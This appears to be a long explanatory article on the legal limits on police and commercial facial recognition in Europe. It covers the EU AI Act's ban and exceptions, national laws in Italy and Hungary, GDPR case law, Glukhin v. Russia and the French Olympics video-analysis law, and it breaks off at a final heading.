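The ban does not apply to a camera that detects abandoned bags, however the police use the alert, because the camera recognises an object. If officers then use the same camera to compare the face of the person who left the bag with a database while that person is still in the station, they are carrying out live identification. They would need an exception to the ban, perhaps the one for a genuine threat of a terrorist attack.

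### The related bans

Three other prohibitions in Article 5 affect cameras in public places. Unlike the ban on live identification, they apply to private companies as well as the police, and to suppliers as well as users.

Clearview AI, an American company, built its face search engine through the kind of indiscriminate scraping that the Act now bans. The ban covers only faces, so it would not stop a company from scraping voices. It also covers building a database rather than searching it, so a police force that searches a collection someone else scraped years ago may not be breaking this rule, although data protection law may still forbid the search.

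The ban on sorting people by sensitive traits applies only if a system assigns individuals to categories, uses their biometric data and aims to infer one of the listed traits, such as race or religion. A camera that guesses someone's religion from their face is therefore illegal. This rule still allows police to estimate the make-up of a crowd as a whole, or to sort people by clothes or accessories such as a headscarf or a cross, which are not bodily features.

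The Commission makes an even finer distinction on race. It considers the ban to cover a system that claims to deduce race from a person's voice, but not one that sorts people by skin colour. This is hard to defend, because anyone who wanted to treat people differently by race could use skin colour as a fairly good substitute. Discrimination law might still apply, but most readers would expect the ban itself to prevent this. The ban also still allows police to label and filter lawfully acquired images, for example by eye colour or tattoos to help identify victims of child abuse.

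Emotion recognition is illegal only in workplaces and educational institutions. Parliament's 2023 text would also have banned its use by police and border guards, but negotiators removed that ban. The remaining ban still applies in some public places, because shops, stadiums and museums are workplaces for their staff. A supermarket may not use cameras to track whether its cashiers look happy, but it may use them to look for customers who seem about to commit a robbery, provided that it has sufficient safeguards and does not track its staff. The ban has an exception for safety reasons, but this does not allow the supermarket to watch its cashiers for signs of theft, because the Commission interprets safety as protecting life and health, not property.

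This distinction is difficult to maintain when one camera films both groups. The Commission accepts that a system meant to detect aggression in a stadium will sometimes also analyse the security guards. It does not consider this a breach if the guards are not the target, but the operator must take precautions and make sure that the guards do not suffer for it. Fatigue and pain do not count as emotions under the Act, so the ban does not cover a system that checks whether a driver is falling asleep.

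Police may also use emotion recognition on a crowd. In one of the Commission's examples, they screen football fans for signs of aggression, and when the system detects them, it switches on live face recognition in that part of the stadium to find known hooligans. The ban covers the face recognition but not the screening, which is legal and classed as high-risk.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

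The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, did not change the ban on live identification. Its main effect on cameras was to delay the rules for high-risk systems. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before those rules were due to apply, and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for biometric systems. Lawmakers said that technical standards and national supervisory authorities were behind schedule, and they feared that complying without them would cost companies much more.

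The delay matters most for retrospective identification, because the Act's main limits on it are among the postponed rules. Under Article 26(10), police who want to search footage for a known suspect or convicted person will need approval from a judge or another authority, within 48 hours at the latest. They will not need approval to identify an unknown suspect using evidence from the crime. The article also forbids police from untargeted use of retrospective identification with no link to a crime, a threat of one or a missing person. This would probably prevent a force from searching a whole day's street footage just to see who had been there. The Commission's guidelines still give the old starting date for Article 26(10), August 2026.

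The high-risk rules take effect in December 2027, but they do not apply to a system already on the market by then unless its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, while those for private users have no final deadline. The exemption covers every unit of the same model, so a supplier that sells one copy of a face recognition system in November 2027 can go on selling that model to supermarkets for years without meeting the new requirements. How much this matters will depend on what counts as a significant change, because suppliers of face recognition software tend to replace their algorithms often.

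The safeguards on live identification still apply to police during the delay. A force must complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before using an exception, because Article 5 itself requires one.

### What the ban leaves uncovered

The ban's largest gap is retrospective identification. In one of the Commission's examples, a man organises a street protest without notifying the city, an offence that carries at most six months in prison. Police take video from street cameras and compare his face with photographs on social media. The AI Act does not prohibit this. The Commission doubts that the search would satisfy the Law Enforcement Directive, a separate law that allows police to process biometric data only when strictly necessary.

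The Act's preamble treats live identification as especially intrusive because it can make people feel constantly watched, may discourage them from demonstrating, and leaves officers little time to correct a mistake before they act. Only the last reason clearly distinguishes live from retrospective identification. Someone who fears being recognised at a protest has good reason to stay at home whether the police will search the video the same day or a week later.

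A better argument for the distinction is that a retrospective search can begin with a crime and a picture of one suspect, whereas a live system has to scan everyone who walks past. But this difference depends on how police choose to search the footage, not on how long they wait. Lawmakers have postponed the rule that would hold police to targeted searches.

The ban also does little to stop governments from building the systems needed for live identification. The Commission describes a city where police install cameras capable of face recognition at places of worship, doctors' offices, pharmacies and bars popular with LGBT people. Installing the cameras does not breach the AI Act until the police start to identify people indiscriminately, which may take no more than a change of settings.

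Member states can fill some of these gaps, because the Act lets them adopt stricter laws on remote biometric identification. Italy's moratorium, which predates the Act, stops private companies from using face recognition cameras in places open to the public.

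## How EU countries use the exceptions

The AI Act's exceptions apply only where national law authorises them, so national parliaments decide how much of the ban applies, within limits set by the Act. Without such a law, police may not use live identification in public, even to look for a kidnapped child. Italy authorised the exceptions in September 2026, after a public dispute with the European Commission. Hungary had gone further in 2025 by allowing face recognition against people who commit petty offences, including attending a banned march.

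### The three exceptions

Police may search for missing people and for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may try to prevent a terrorist attack or a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety. They may also look for people suspected or convicted of certain serious crimes.

The wording is looser for terrorism than for other threats. A threat to life must be imminent, but a terrorist attack need only be "genuine and foreseeable". A government could try to use that phrase to justify scanning crowds at any large event during a high alert. An authority that read "genuine" strictly would want evidence of a threat to that particular event.

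Police can scan for a suspect only if the crime is listed in the Act's Annex II and carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned. The annex has 16 entries, including terrorism, murder, rape, kidnapping, drug trafficking and organised or armed robbery. Theft, burglary and fraud are not listed. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the EU has no common definition of serious crimes, so the same exception can have different effects in different countries. If an environmental crime carries up to five years in prison in one country and up to three in its neighbour, police could scan a station for the suspect in the first country but not in the second.

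### Before police switch on a camera

National law must specify which exceptions police may use, for which of the listed crimes, and who approves each use. The government must send these rules to the Commission within 30 days of adopting them.

The police force then has to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment. This describes how and why the force will use the system, for how long and how often, which groups it will affect, what harm it could do to them, and how staff will supervise it and reduce the risks. Data protection law may also require a separate assessment. When the Future of Privacy Forum published its analysis, the Commission had not yet issued a template for the fundamental rights assessment.

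The force must also register the system in an EU database, but the Act puts police systems in a section that the public cannot see.

Finally, a judge or an independent administrative authority must approve each use in advance. The approver must be satisfied, based on objective evidence or clear indications, that the use is necessary and proportionate, and must limit it to a specific time, place and set of people. This review overlaps with the police force's own assessment, as the Commission intended.

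If detectives learn that a man wanted for murder will probably leave by train from a city's main station over the weekend, they can ask a judge for permission to use facial recognition to look for him there on those two days. Their country's law must cover murder, and they must have assessed and registered the system. The judge should consider whether officers with a photograph could find him just as well. If the judge agrees, the police may search for him but may not add a few hundred other wanted people to the watchlist just because the cameras are running. This limit is the main practical difference from the British deployments, whose watchlists contain thousands of faces.

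### Emergencies, human checks and notification

When police cannot realistically get approval in time, they may start without it and register the system afterwards, but they must request approval within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop immediately and delete all the data and results. An operation that lasts an afternoon could therefore end before anyone outside the police has considered it. Deleting the data would limit its further use but would not undo a stop or search that had already happened.

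The rule against arresting someone solely because of a match already applies. But the requirement for two people to confirm the match is in Article 14 of the Act, one of the high-risk rules that lawmakers postponed to December 2027. Until then, police can apparently rely on a single check lawfully. Article 14 also lets countries exempt police from the second check if they consider it disproportionate.

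After each use, the police must notify the national data protection authority and the market surveillance authority, which enforces the AI Act. The notifications leave out sensitive operational data. Both authorities report to the Commission every year, and the Commission publishes totals. Notification comes too late to stop a bad deployment, but it could expose a police force that routinely claims an emergency.

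### Countries that allow less

A country can allow all three exceptions, allow only some of them, or do nothing and keep the ban complete. It can also adopt stricter rules than the Act's, for example by requiring a judge's approval where the Act allows approval by an independent agency, or by limiting private companies as well as police.

Under the EU treaties, Denmark has opted out of EU law on policing and criminal justice, so the ban does not bind its police. Ireland is bound only to the extent that it has joined the EU's rules on police and judicial cooperation. In the other member states, a government that wants live identification has to win a vote in parliament or, as in Italy, use powers that parliament has delegated to it. A government does not need a new law to allow less than the Act permits.

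### Italy before the decree

In 2021, before the AI Act was adopted, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, rejected the interior ministry's plan for police to use Sari Real Time, a live facial recognition system that would have compared passing faces with a watchlist. The Garante found that the system had no adequate legal basis and could extend surveillance from a few suspects to everyone.

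Parliament adopted the moratorium on face recognition in public places later that year. According to Rete Diritti Umani Digitali, an exception lets police install and use such systems with a favourable opinion from the Garante, or without one when they work for a court or prosecutor in a criminal investigation. The moratorium would have expired at the end of 2025 if parliament had not accepted an amendment by Riccardo Magi, an MP for the small liberal party +Europa.

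In practice, this exception for police covered only retrospective identification. Live identification was illegal because Italy had no law authorising it under the AI Act's exceptions. The network could not verify that the police were complying, because the authorities repeatedly invoked state secrecy when it asked for information.

### The June 2026 draft

The Italian government approved a draft decree on 10 June 2026 and sent it to parliament two weeks later. *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (Camera dei Deputati, 2026) would have allowed all three exceptions. It also included a separate scheme for retrospective identification at stadiums, marches and other events.

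| | Preventing threats and finding missing people | Criminal investigations | Retrospective identification after a crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves | A prosecutor | A judge, at a prosecutor's request | The police officer in charge |
| Time limit | 15 days, renewable | 15 days, renewable | Data deleted after seven days |
| In an emergency | Police start after telling the prosecutor, who decides within 48 hours | Police or a prosecutor start, and a judge decides within 72 hours | No special rule |

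Only a senior officer, such as the provincial police chief, could request preventive use. The request had to specify the purpose, area, duration, people sought, database and technology. Police could build the watchlist from their own records, those of other public bodies or lawfully acquired images, and could include people whose names they did not know. They could not use databases built by indiscriminate scraping.

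Under the draft, if police broke the rules on preventive use or failed to get approval, they had to stop using the system, delete the data and make no use of the results. The system also had to keep unalterable logs for five years. In these respects the draft was at least as strict as the AI Act.

The time limit was weak because a prosecutor could renew an approval for another 15 days whenever the conditions still applied, and the draft set no maximum number of renewals. Cameras could therefore run in the same district for months during a search for one missing person or a lasting terrorist threat. The Act requires only that the period be no longer than strictly necessary, so the total length would depend largely on how critically prosecutors reviewed repeated requests.

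A prosecutor may also not be independent enough to give the approval. In 2021 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled in an Estonian case about phone records that a prosecutor who directs an investigation cannot also authorise access to the data. Italian prosecutors belong to the judiciary and do not take orders from the government, and in preventive cases there may be no investigation to direct. But the prosecutor's office that approves a search may later bring charges against the person found. At hearings in July, some critics asked parliament to delete the article on preventive use.

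Police would notify the Garante after each use, but only once the prosecutor or judge had cleared them to do so. That clearance could be delayed for three months, and then for three more, so the Garante might learn of a deployment half a year after it ended. Police could also report repeated uses in batches.

The scheme for events was the most far-reaching. Cameras at the entrances to stadiums and other places with public order concerns would have measured the face of everyone who came in and stored the result with the name and seat number from their ticket. If someone then committed or attempted any crime, police could have compared the suspect's face with that database without approval from a prosecutor or judge. Venue operators and event organisers could have paid for the equipment and lent it to the police free of charge.

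The plan would have given police a searchable, named list of everyone at a match, including the great majority who were under no suspicion. The government could argue that this was not live identification, since the comparison came later. Padella (2026), in *AI Act all'italiana*, listed these databases among the draft's most sensitive points and warned that the draft's exceptions and weak controls could make the European safeguards meaningless. The scheme also came close to the indiscriminate scraping of faces from CCTV footage, which the draft itself prohibited.

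### The Commission's warning

Euronews' *Riconoscimento facciale* (2026) reported the European Commission's response to the dispute on 30 July. Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, il governo approva il decreto* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the AI Act bans face recognition in publicly accessible spaces. The spokesperson added that the Commission did not want AI to be used to monitor where people go every day. The Italian government replied that it would continue to respect European law.

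The spokesperson's statement was too broad. The Act lets a country allow exceptions to the ban, and *Stop UE a Italia su riconoscimento facciale* (Magenta, 2026) lists the three circumstances in which police may use live identification. The ban also does not cover retrospective identification, which was the purpose of the event databases. A more precise objection would have been that EU law on police data requires such processing to be strictly necessary, and measuring every visitor's face in advance is not. The warning still had political force because Forza Italia, a junior party in the governing coalition, was already at odds with Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni's Fratelli d'Italia over the decree.

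### The decree of August 2026

Italy's cabinet approved a revised decree on 4 August. The main changes concern the collection of biometric data in public places, according to Il Post's *È stato approvato il decreto sul riconoscimento facciale, con qualche modifica* (2026). Under the new rule for events, as described in Il Giornale's *Via libera del governo al decreto sul riconoscimento facciale* (2026), police may keep images from a square, stadium or march but may not process the faces in advance. They can run face recognition on the images only after a crime, and must delete the images after seven days.

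This is an improvement for people at events where nothing happens, because nobody measures their faces. It makes less difference when a crime does occur, because software generally has to measure the other faces in a crowd to find one on stored video. The revised decree is meant to prevent police from searching large archives of images for a suspect by letting them use the system only to confirm the identity of someone they already suspect. How well this works will depend on how much evidence police need before they can call someone a suspect.

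The government also presented a double check by prosecutor and judge as a new safeguard, but the June draft already gave preventive cases to prosecutors and criminal investigations to judges. Francesco Paolo Sisto, the deputy justice minister, said the two divide the scrutiny according to the situation. This suggests that most uses still need only one approval, and that the double check applies mainly in investigations, where a prosecutor makes the request and a judge decides.

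The draft's seven-day rule has also been given too much credit. It applied to recordings for retrospective identification, while results from live identification fell under the ordinary retention periods for police data unless the use turned out to be unauthorised.

### What Italy has switched on

The decree became Legislative Decree 160 of 9 September 2026 and took effect on 30 September, according to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026). It allows police to identify people in real time in the permitted cases, with approval from a prosecutor or judge, and bans face databases built by mass web scraping.

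The next day Biometric Update published McConvey (2026), *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition*, which refers to an Italian "deployment". The date suggests that only the legal power had taken effect, since a police force would still have needed an assessed and registered system and approval for a particular search before using the technology.

Police may also have to wait for more rules before they can use these systems. The June draft required the interior ministry to set minimum accuracy standards for live systems, procedures for detecting bias, and the technical information that police must attach to each request. It gave the ministry three months to issue separate rules for retrospective identification at events. If the final decree kept that deadline, those rules are due at the end of December 2026.

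The decree's rules on face recognition are about the police, so they give shops and cinemas no new permission to use it. The moratorium was to last until parliament adopted comprehensive legislation or until the end of 2027, whichever came first. The decree can hardly count as comprehensive legislation because it deals only with police use, though a company might argue that it does.

### Hungary

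Hungary's parliament passed its rules on 18 March 2025, and they took effect on 15 April. They banned assemblies that break the country's 2021 law against showing or promoting homosexuality to minors, which gave police grounds to prohibit Budapest Pride, the annual march for LGBT rights. Anyone who attended a banned assembly risked a fine of up to 200,000 forints (about €500). Parliament also let police use face recognition to identify people suspected of any petty offence, not just offences punishable by detention as before.

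None of the AI Act's exceptions allows police to scan people live for attending a prohibited march, which is not a listed crime and carries no prison sentence. If Hungarian police had scanned the marchers live, they would have broken the ban, regardless of national law.

The legal argument was over whether Hungary's system counts as live or retrospective. Hungarian police send images to a state forensic institute, which compares them with a national database of photographs from identity documents. The government could describe this as retrospective. The Hungarian Civil Liberties Union and European digital rights groups argued that police could send images during a march and receive results fast enough for the system to count as live. They also argued that the threat of identification would deter people from attending, one of the harms the ban is meant to prevent.

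If the search was retrospective, the AI Act offered much less protection, because its main limits on such searches had not taken effect in 2025. Lawmakers have since postponed them. Opponents would have had to rely on data protection law and the right to peaceful assembly. Those are good grounds, since it is hard to see how identifying people in order to fine them for marching could be strictly necessary. But a court case takes far longer than the weeks between a police ban and a march.

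The Commission said it was examining the Hungarian rules. In June 2025 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, publicly called on the authorities to let the march go ahead, but this political appeal did not stop the police from prohibiting it. The city's mayor, Gergely Karácsony, then declared the march a municipal event, and well over 100,000 people took part on 28 June. In July the police announced that they would not take action against those who had attended.

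Budapest Pride had its largest march ever even though participants were explicitly threatened with face recognition and fines. This is some evidence against the claim that face recognition keeps people away from protests. But the ban itself probably drew many people who would not otherwise have come, and people for whom being identified was too risky may still have stayed at home. Face recognition might deter more people from a smaller march in a provincial town, which would attract less attention and offer less safety in numbers.

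### Germany and Sweden

In Germany, the 16 states write most of the law on policing, so they partly decide whether to use the exceptions. Hesse changed its police law in December 2024, and its police began live identification around Frankfurt's main station in July 2025. With a court order, they may look for missing people, victims of crimes such as abduction and trafficking, and people who pose a terrorist threat. Italy's preventive scheme is similar, but a prosecutor authorises it instead of a judge. Police in some other German states have no power to use live identification.

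Sweden's government has also drafted a law to let its police use live identification. McConvey described Italy's move in October 2026 as part of a flurry of activity across Europe. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights is monitoring this activity.

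## European data protection and human rights law

Data protection law usually stops a supermarket from scanning every customer's face to look for known thieves, though the AI Act's ban does not. The GDPR, which took effect in 2018, covers businesses and most public bodies, and the Law Enforcement Directive covers the police. The AI Act left both in force. According to its preamble, national regulators had already used the GDPR to prohibit remote identification outside policing. The European Convention on Human Rights adds another test and also binds countries outside the EU, such as Britain.

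### Article 9 of the GDPR

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing especially sensitive data, including biometric data used to identify a person uniquely, but lists ten exceptions. An organisation that relies on an exception must still follow the GDPR's general rules, such as collecting no more data than it needs.

Article 9 of the GDPR does not cover ordinary street video until software measures the faces in it to tell people apart. It therefore does not cover a camera that counts passengers, or an advertising screen that guesses a viewer's age, provided the screen does not recognise the same viewer later. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the AI Act defines biometric data more broadly, without requiring that the data could identify someone uniquely. An emotion recognition system can therefore use what the AI Act defines as biometric data without falling under Article 9 of the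 GDPR.

Consent is the most natural exception for companies to invoke, but it must be explicit, informed, freely given and obtained before processing starts. A camera that scans everyone cannot meet these conditions, because it has to measure a person's face before it can tell whether they have agreed. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, gave the example of a hotel whose cameras alert the manager when a VIP arrives in its 2020 guidelines on video devices. Even though every VIP has consented, the system is unlawful unless all the other guests have too, because it measures their faces to check whether they are VIPs. Walking past a sign at the door does not count as explicit consent.

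Consent can work at a gate if people sign up for it, there is an ordinary entrance next to it, and the camera does not measure people who use that entrance.

The exception for substantial public interest requires a basis in EU or national law. That law must be proportionate and include specific safeguards for the people affected. Without such a law, a shop cannot use the exception by arguing that preventing theft is in the public interest, even if the public benefits from lower prices and safer shops.

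### Shops, schools, airports, stadiums and cities

The Spanish supermarket chain Mercadona tested face recognition in 48 shops, according to Letslaw's *Mercadona sanctioned by the AEPD*. The system was used to identify people with criminal convictions or restraining orders. The company said it would store no information on other customers and would delete footage after 0.3 seconds, according to ITPro's *Supermarket chain faces GDPR probe over facial recognition system*. Spain's data protection authority opened an investigation after reading about the system in the press and fined Mercadona in July 2021.

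Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Spanish DPA Fines Supermarket Chain 2,520,000 EUR* explains that the authority found that none of the exceptions in Article 9 applied. It also found the scanning unnecessary and disproportionate, and criticised Mercadona's impact assessment for leaving out the risks to employees. The system had processed the biometric data of everyone who came in, including children, to find a few people. Mercadona ended the pilot and paid €2.52 million, after a 20% reduction for paying voluntarily.

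Fast deletion did not save Mercadona, because Article 9 covers the comparison itself, however briefly the data exist.

An upper secondary school in Skellefteå, in northern Sweden, used face recognition for three weeks in 2018 to register the attendance of 22 pupils. The school had obtained consent, but the Swedish data protection authority did not accept it and fined the municipal school board 200,000 kronor (about €19,000) in August 2019. Pupils depend on their school for their grades and much else, so in the authority's view they were not free to refuse. Teachers could also have taken attendance without face recognition. Staff similarly depend on their employer, which makes it difficult for a shop to rely on their consent.

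Passengers' consent may not be enough to make a biometric system lawful. Spain's regulator fined the airport operator Aena €10,043,002 in November 2025 over boarding by face recognition, TodoAlicante (2025) reported. The fine was for failing to carry out a valid impact assessment beforehand, which Article 35 requires for high-risk processing whether or not people consent. Aena said that passengers had given informed and voluntary consent, and announced an appeal. The Spanish Eye's *Spain suspends biometric processing inside all major airports* (2025) reports that the system collected passengers' biometric data and all the information on their identity documents and boarding passes, which is more than a human check normally needs. Aena cannot resume the processing until it has completed a proper assessment. The suspension could therefore be temporary, whereas Mercadona would have needed a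 new law.

Denmark's data protection act is such a law. It allows the national regulator to authorise a private organisation to process sensitive data for reasons of substantial public interest. In 2019 the regulator authorised the football club Brøndby to scan spectators for banned fans. The club had to inform spectators about the cameras and could not keep the biometric data of people who did not match a banned fan.

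Brøndby and Mercadona both scanned every visitor's face to find a few people on a list. Brøndby had a stronger reason, because violence in a crowded stand endangers other spectators, while most shop theft harms only the shop. But the decisive difference was probably that Danish law allowed the club to apply for permission. The GDPR lets each member state decide whether to offer that option, so the same camera can be lawful in one country and unlawful in another.

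The GDPR can also stop city surveillance that a ban on face recognition would not cover. In January 2024 Italy's regulator, the Garante, fined the city of Trento €50,000 over two EU-funded research projects on using AI to detect threats to public safety. The projects used video from street cameras, sound from street microphones and messages from social media. The city said it had anonymised the data, but the Garante found the anonymisation inadequate and no legal basis for the processing. It ordered the city to delete the data.

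### Police and strict necessity

The GDPR does not apply when police investigate or prevent crime. Article 10 of the Law Enforcement Directive applies instead, and allows police to process biometric data only where "strictly necessary" and with appropriate safeguards. The processing must also either have a basis in law, protect someone's vital interests, or concern data that the person has clearly made public. Consent is not one of these grounds, so police could not make a scan lawful by asking passers-by to agree.

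The Court of Justice of the EU has interpreted strict necessity in cases about fingerprints, photographs and DNA. The first came from Bulgaria, where police registered the biometric and genetic data of everyone under formal investigation for an intentional offence. A person accused of taking part in a criminal group refused to be registered. In January 2023 the Court ruled that such systematic collection breaches EU law, according to Agence Europe's *EU law does not allow for systematic collection of sensitive personal data*. The Bulgarian court then asked how to apply the ruling. The Court of Justice answered in November 2024 that the police themselves must assess whether collection is strictly necessary, rather than collect by default and leave a judge to find the reasons, according to the law journal eucrim.

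Digital Watch's *CJEU* describes the Court's judgment against another Bulgarian rule, which let police store the biometric and genetic data of everyone convicted of an intentional offence until they died. The Court objected that not all offenders present the same risk, and required periodic reviews of whether storage is still necessary.

The Court of Justice of the EU's *A police authority may, in a criminal investigation, collect biometric data* (2026) summarises the latest ruling, given on 19 March 2026. French police had detained a man in Paris in May 2020 for organising a demonstration without notice, and he refused to give his fingerprints or be photographed. A court fined him €300 for refusing, although it acquitted him of the offence for which police had wanted the data. The Court of Justice held that reasonable suspicion of an offence is not enough to justify collecting biometric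 data. Police must give clear reasons in each case, though these can be brief, and a penalty for refusing is valid only if the collection was strictly necessary.

If police need more than suspicion to photograph one detained man, they would seem to need much more to measure the faces of thousands of people they do not suspect. This argument is strong but untested, because none of these cases involved a face recognition camera. A government could reply that the rulings concern records police keep, while a live system deletes most people's data at once. It could also point out that the Court accepts collection for a specific reason, such as finding one dangerous suspect.

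According to the AI Act's preamble, the ban on live identification takes priority over Article 10 of the Law Enforcement Directive because the ban and its exceptions regulate that use exhaustively. Article 10 therefore matters most for retrospective identification, where the AI Act's limits do not apply until December 2027. Until then, Article 10 is the main EU rule that could stop police from running face recognition on a day's worth of street video.

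A dispute in Hamburg shows how uncertain that protection is. After riots at the G20 summit in 2017, the city's police collected huge amounts of video and photographs, including recordings from public transport and from members of the public. They used software to measure all the faces so they could search for suspects. In December 2018 Hamburg's data protection commissioner ordered the police to delete the resulting database, because it covered masses of people unconnected to the riots and because no law specifically allowed it. An administrative court overturned the order in October 2019, accepting the general data protection provision the police relied on as a legal basis. The police deleted the database in 2020, when they no longer needed it. The Court of Justice's later rulings would have strengthened the commissioner's case, since the police had measured every face without considering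 whether each was relevant.

### The human rights test and Glukhin v. Russia

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life, including some of what people do in public. A government that interferes with private life must show that its action had a legal basis, with rules clear enough to prevent arbitrary use, and pursued a legitimate aim, such as preventing crime. It must also show that the action was necessary in a democratic society, meaning that it met a pressing social need and was proportionate, with a benefit that justified the intrusion.

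Palmiotto and Menendez Gonzalez, in *Facial Recognition Technology, Democracy and Human Rights*, identify *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) as the European Court of Human Rights' first judgment on whether face recognition is compatible with human rights. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of an activist who was facing prison for peaceful protests. Police found pictures of him on Telegram, identified him in less than two days, and arrested him at a metro station a week after the protest. A Moscow court fined him 20,000 roubles (about €283) for failing to notify the authorities of a one-man demonstration that used a "quickly (de)assembled object", the cardboard figure.

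Glukhin first had to establish that the police had used face recognition. Russian law did not require them to record its use or tell him about it. He said that officers had told him the metro cameras had recognised him, and the Russian government neither denied this nor offered another explanation for how he was identified so quickly. The Court accepted his account. If it had required official records as proof, a government could defeat such a claim by not keeping any.

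The judges accepted that Russian law gave the police some authority, but strongly doubted that the law was adequate. It allowed biometric processing in connection with any court proceedings and did not limit whom police could look for or why. The government had not pointed to any procedure for authorising or supervising the searches. The judges then assumed that the police were pursuing a legitimate aim, the prevention of crime, and decided the case on whether the police's actions were necessary.

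The Court considered face recognition particularly intrusive and required the highest level of justification for live use. The data were also especially sensitive because they revealed Glukhin's political opinions. The offence was minor, and nobody had accused him of violence, damage or blocking traffic. The Court unanimously found that there was no pressing social need to use the technology against him and that Russia had violated his rights to private life and freedom of expression. It awarded him €9,800 in damages and €6,400 in costs.

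In Glukhin v. Russia, police identified a protester retrospectively from Telegram pictures, then used live facial recognition to find him in the metro. The European Court of Human Rights condemned both searches, although it treated the live one as worse. The European Convention on Human Rights can therefore protect protesters whom police identify from stored video, while the AI Act's ban does not. Hungary's rules on banned marches look especially vulnerable because attending such a march, like Glukhin's offence, is only a minor offence. The judgment is also relevant in Denmark, where the Convention binds the police but the AI Act's ban does not.

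The Court expressly declined to decide whether face recognition is justified in general, and it accepted that fighting serious crime depends heavily on modern identification techniques. Russia was also an easy case, and a country whose police search for a murder suspect under a detailed law, with a judge's approval, would be much more likely to pass every part of the test. In 2020 the Court of Appeal in London likewise faulted the rules under which police in South Wales scanned crowds, but it did not rule out live identification itself.

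Storing pictures may alone be enough for the Convention to apply. In an earlier case against Britain, the Court found that police interfere with private life when they store photographs to which they could apply face recognition. Such storage is lawful only if the government can justify it. The same argument could have been used against Italy's abandoned plan to measure everyone entering a stadium.

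### How close these laws come to a ban

Article 9 of the GDPR effectively bans businesses from scanning everyone who enters, unless national law provides an exception. It is in some ways stricter than the AI Act because it covers both live and retrospective identification by any private company, whether or not the place is open to the public. Strict necessity and the human rights test work more like a duty for police to justify each use. They rule out indiscriminate scanning much more clearly than a targeted search.

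The main weakness is that enforcement can come too late. Mercadona's cameras were already running when the regulator started to investigate, and Glukhin waited almost three and a half years from his application to his judgment. By then Russia had left the Convention, and its government had stopped communicating with the Court. The GDPR requires an operator to assess high-risk processing in advance and to consult the regulator if it cannot reduce the risk sufficiently. The Garante's objection to the Sari Real Time system shows that early scrutiny can work. But the regulator has to know about the plan, and a company that skips the assessment is unlikely to consult it.

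Each decision also binds only the parties to it. After the Mercadona fine, another Spanish supermarket could still argue that its cameras were more proportionate. It would probably lose, but a regulator would have to investigate first. Under an explicit ban, the regulator would only have to prove that the shop used face recognition, not assess whether each purpose justified the intrusion.

Lawmakers can also supply a missing legal basis, as Italy did with its 2026 decree, five years after the Garante rejected Sari Real Time. Privacy campaigners who win such a case may therefore only have persuaded the government to legislate. But a new statute must meet the same European standards. The Court of Justice found a Bulgarian statute requiring police registration contrary to EU law because it left no room to assess individual cases. A parliament can authorise limited use of face recognition, but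 passing a statute is not enough to make general scanning lawful.

### Proposals to change the GDPR

The European Commission proposed amending Article 9 in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Lexgo's *The Digital Omnibus GDPR update* describes two new exceptions. One would allow biometric verification if the data and the means of checking them remain under the person's sole control. The other would allow AI developers to process sensitive data they come across incidentally during training.

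Neither exception would legalise a camera that scans a crowd. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a draft that member states discussed in February 2026, allowed only one-to-one verification and excluded searches of a database. It also required verification to have a basis in EU or national law, and operators to choose the least intrusive of equally effective methods. A traveller's face template could stay on their phone, or the airport could store it in encrypted form if only the traveller held the key. The central archive at Milan's Linate airport would probably have failed this test. The exception for AI training did not apply where a developer needed the sensitive data, so it would be of little use to a company training face recognition.

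The EDPB and EDPS (2026), the EU's data protection bodies, welcomed the exception for verification under a person's sole control. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, opposes the exception even with the Council's additional conditions. It fears that companies would come to treat face checks as a normal way to log in or enter, even where a less intrusive method would work. The industry association Eurosmart (2026) wants the exception to cover identification too, provided that no single organisation can read the stored biometric data. That would be a much larger change, because secure storage protects people in the database from leaks but does not stop a camera from checking everyone else against it.

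The Commission also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data so that information would no longer count as personal for a company that had no realistic means of identifying the person. A shop that recognised returning customers without knowing their names might then have argued that the GDPR did not apply to it. According to Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, the member states have dropped the new definition, at least on the face of it, but want new rules on pseudonymised data.

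According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), another article would confirm that companies can rely on their legitimate interests when they use personal data to develop or operate AI. This could give operators of behaviour-detecting cameras more legal certainty. It would not by itself help a shop that identifies people by their faces, because a legitimate interest is not one of the exceptions in Article 9.

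The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against. Rudl expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, after which the two sides have to agree on a final text.

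## France and Britain: special rules in place of a ban

French police may use software that watches crowds for signs of danger, such as a fall or an abandoned bag, but a statute forbids using it to recognise faces. British police use facial recognition on the street, and no statute sets out when they may do so. Britain is outside the EU, so the AI Act's ban does not apply there, but British police must comply with the European Convention on Human Rights.

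### The French Olympics law

France wrote its rule for the 2024 Olympics in Paris. Article 10 of a law of 19 May 2023 let police, firefighters and the security staff of the railways and the Paris metro run analysis software on video from fixed cameras and drones. They could use it only at sporting, recreational and cultural events whose size or circumstances created a particular risk of terrorism or serious threats to people's safety. The prefect, who represents the national government locally, had to authorise each use.

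A government decree lists eight things the software may flag: abandoned objects, weapons, people or vehicles going against the flow, people or vehicles in a closed or sensitive zone, someone on the ground after a fall, crowd movement, excessive crowd density, and fire.

The statute prohibits facial recognition and any other use of biometric data. The software may not link its results automatically with other databases, and an alert cannot by itself justify a decision about anyone. If someone leaves a suitcase on a platform, the software can alert an operator, who decides whether to send a guard.

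Some of these limits are easier to change than others. The government could add a ninth event by another decree, but adding facial recognition would require a vote in parliament.

### What the trial found

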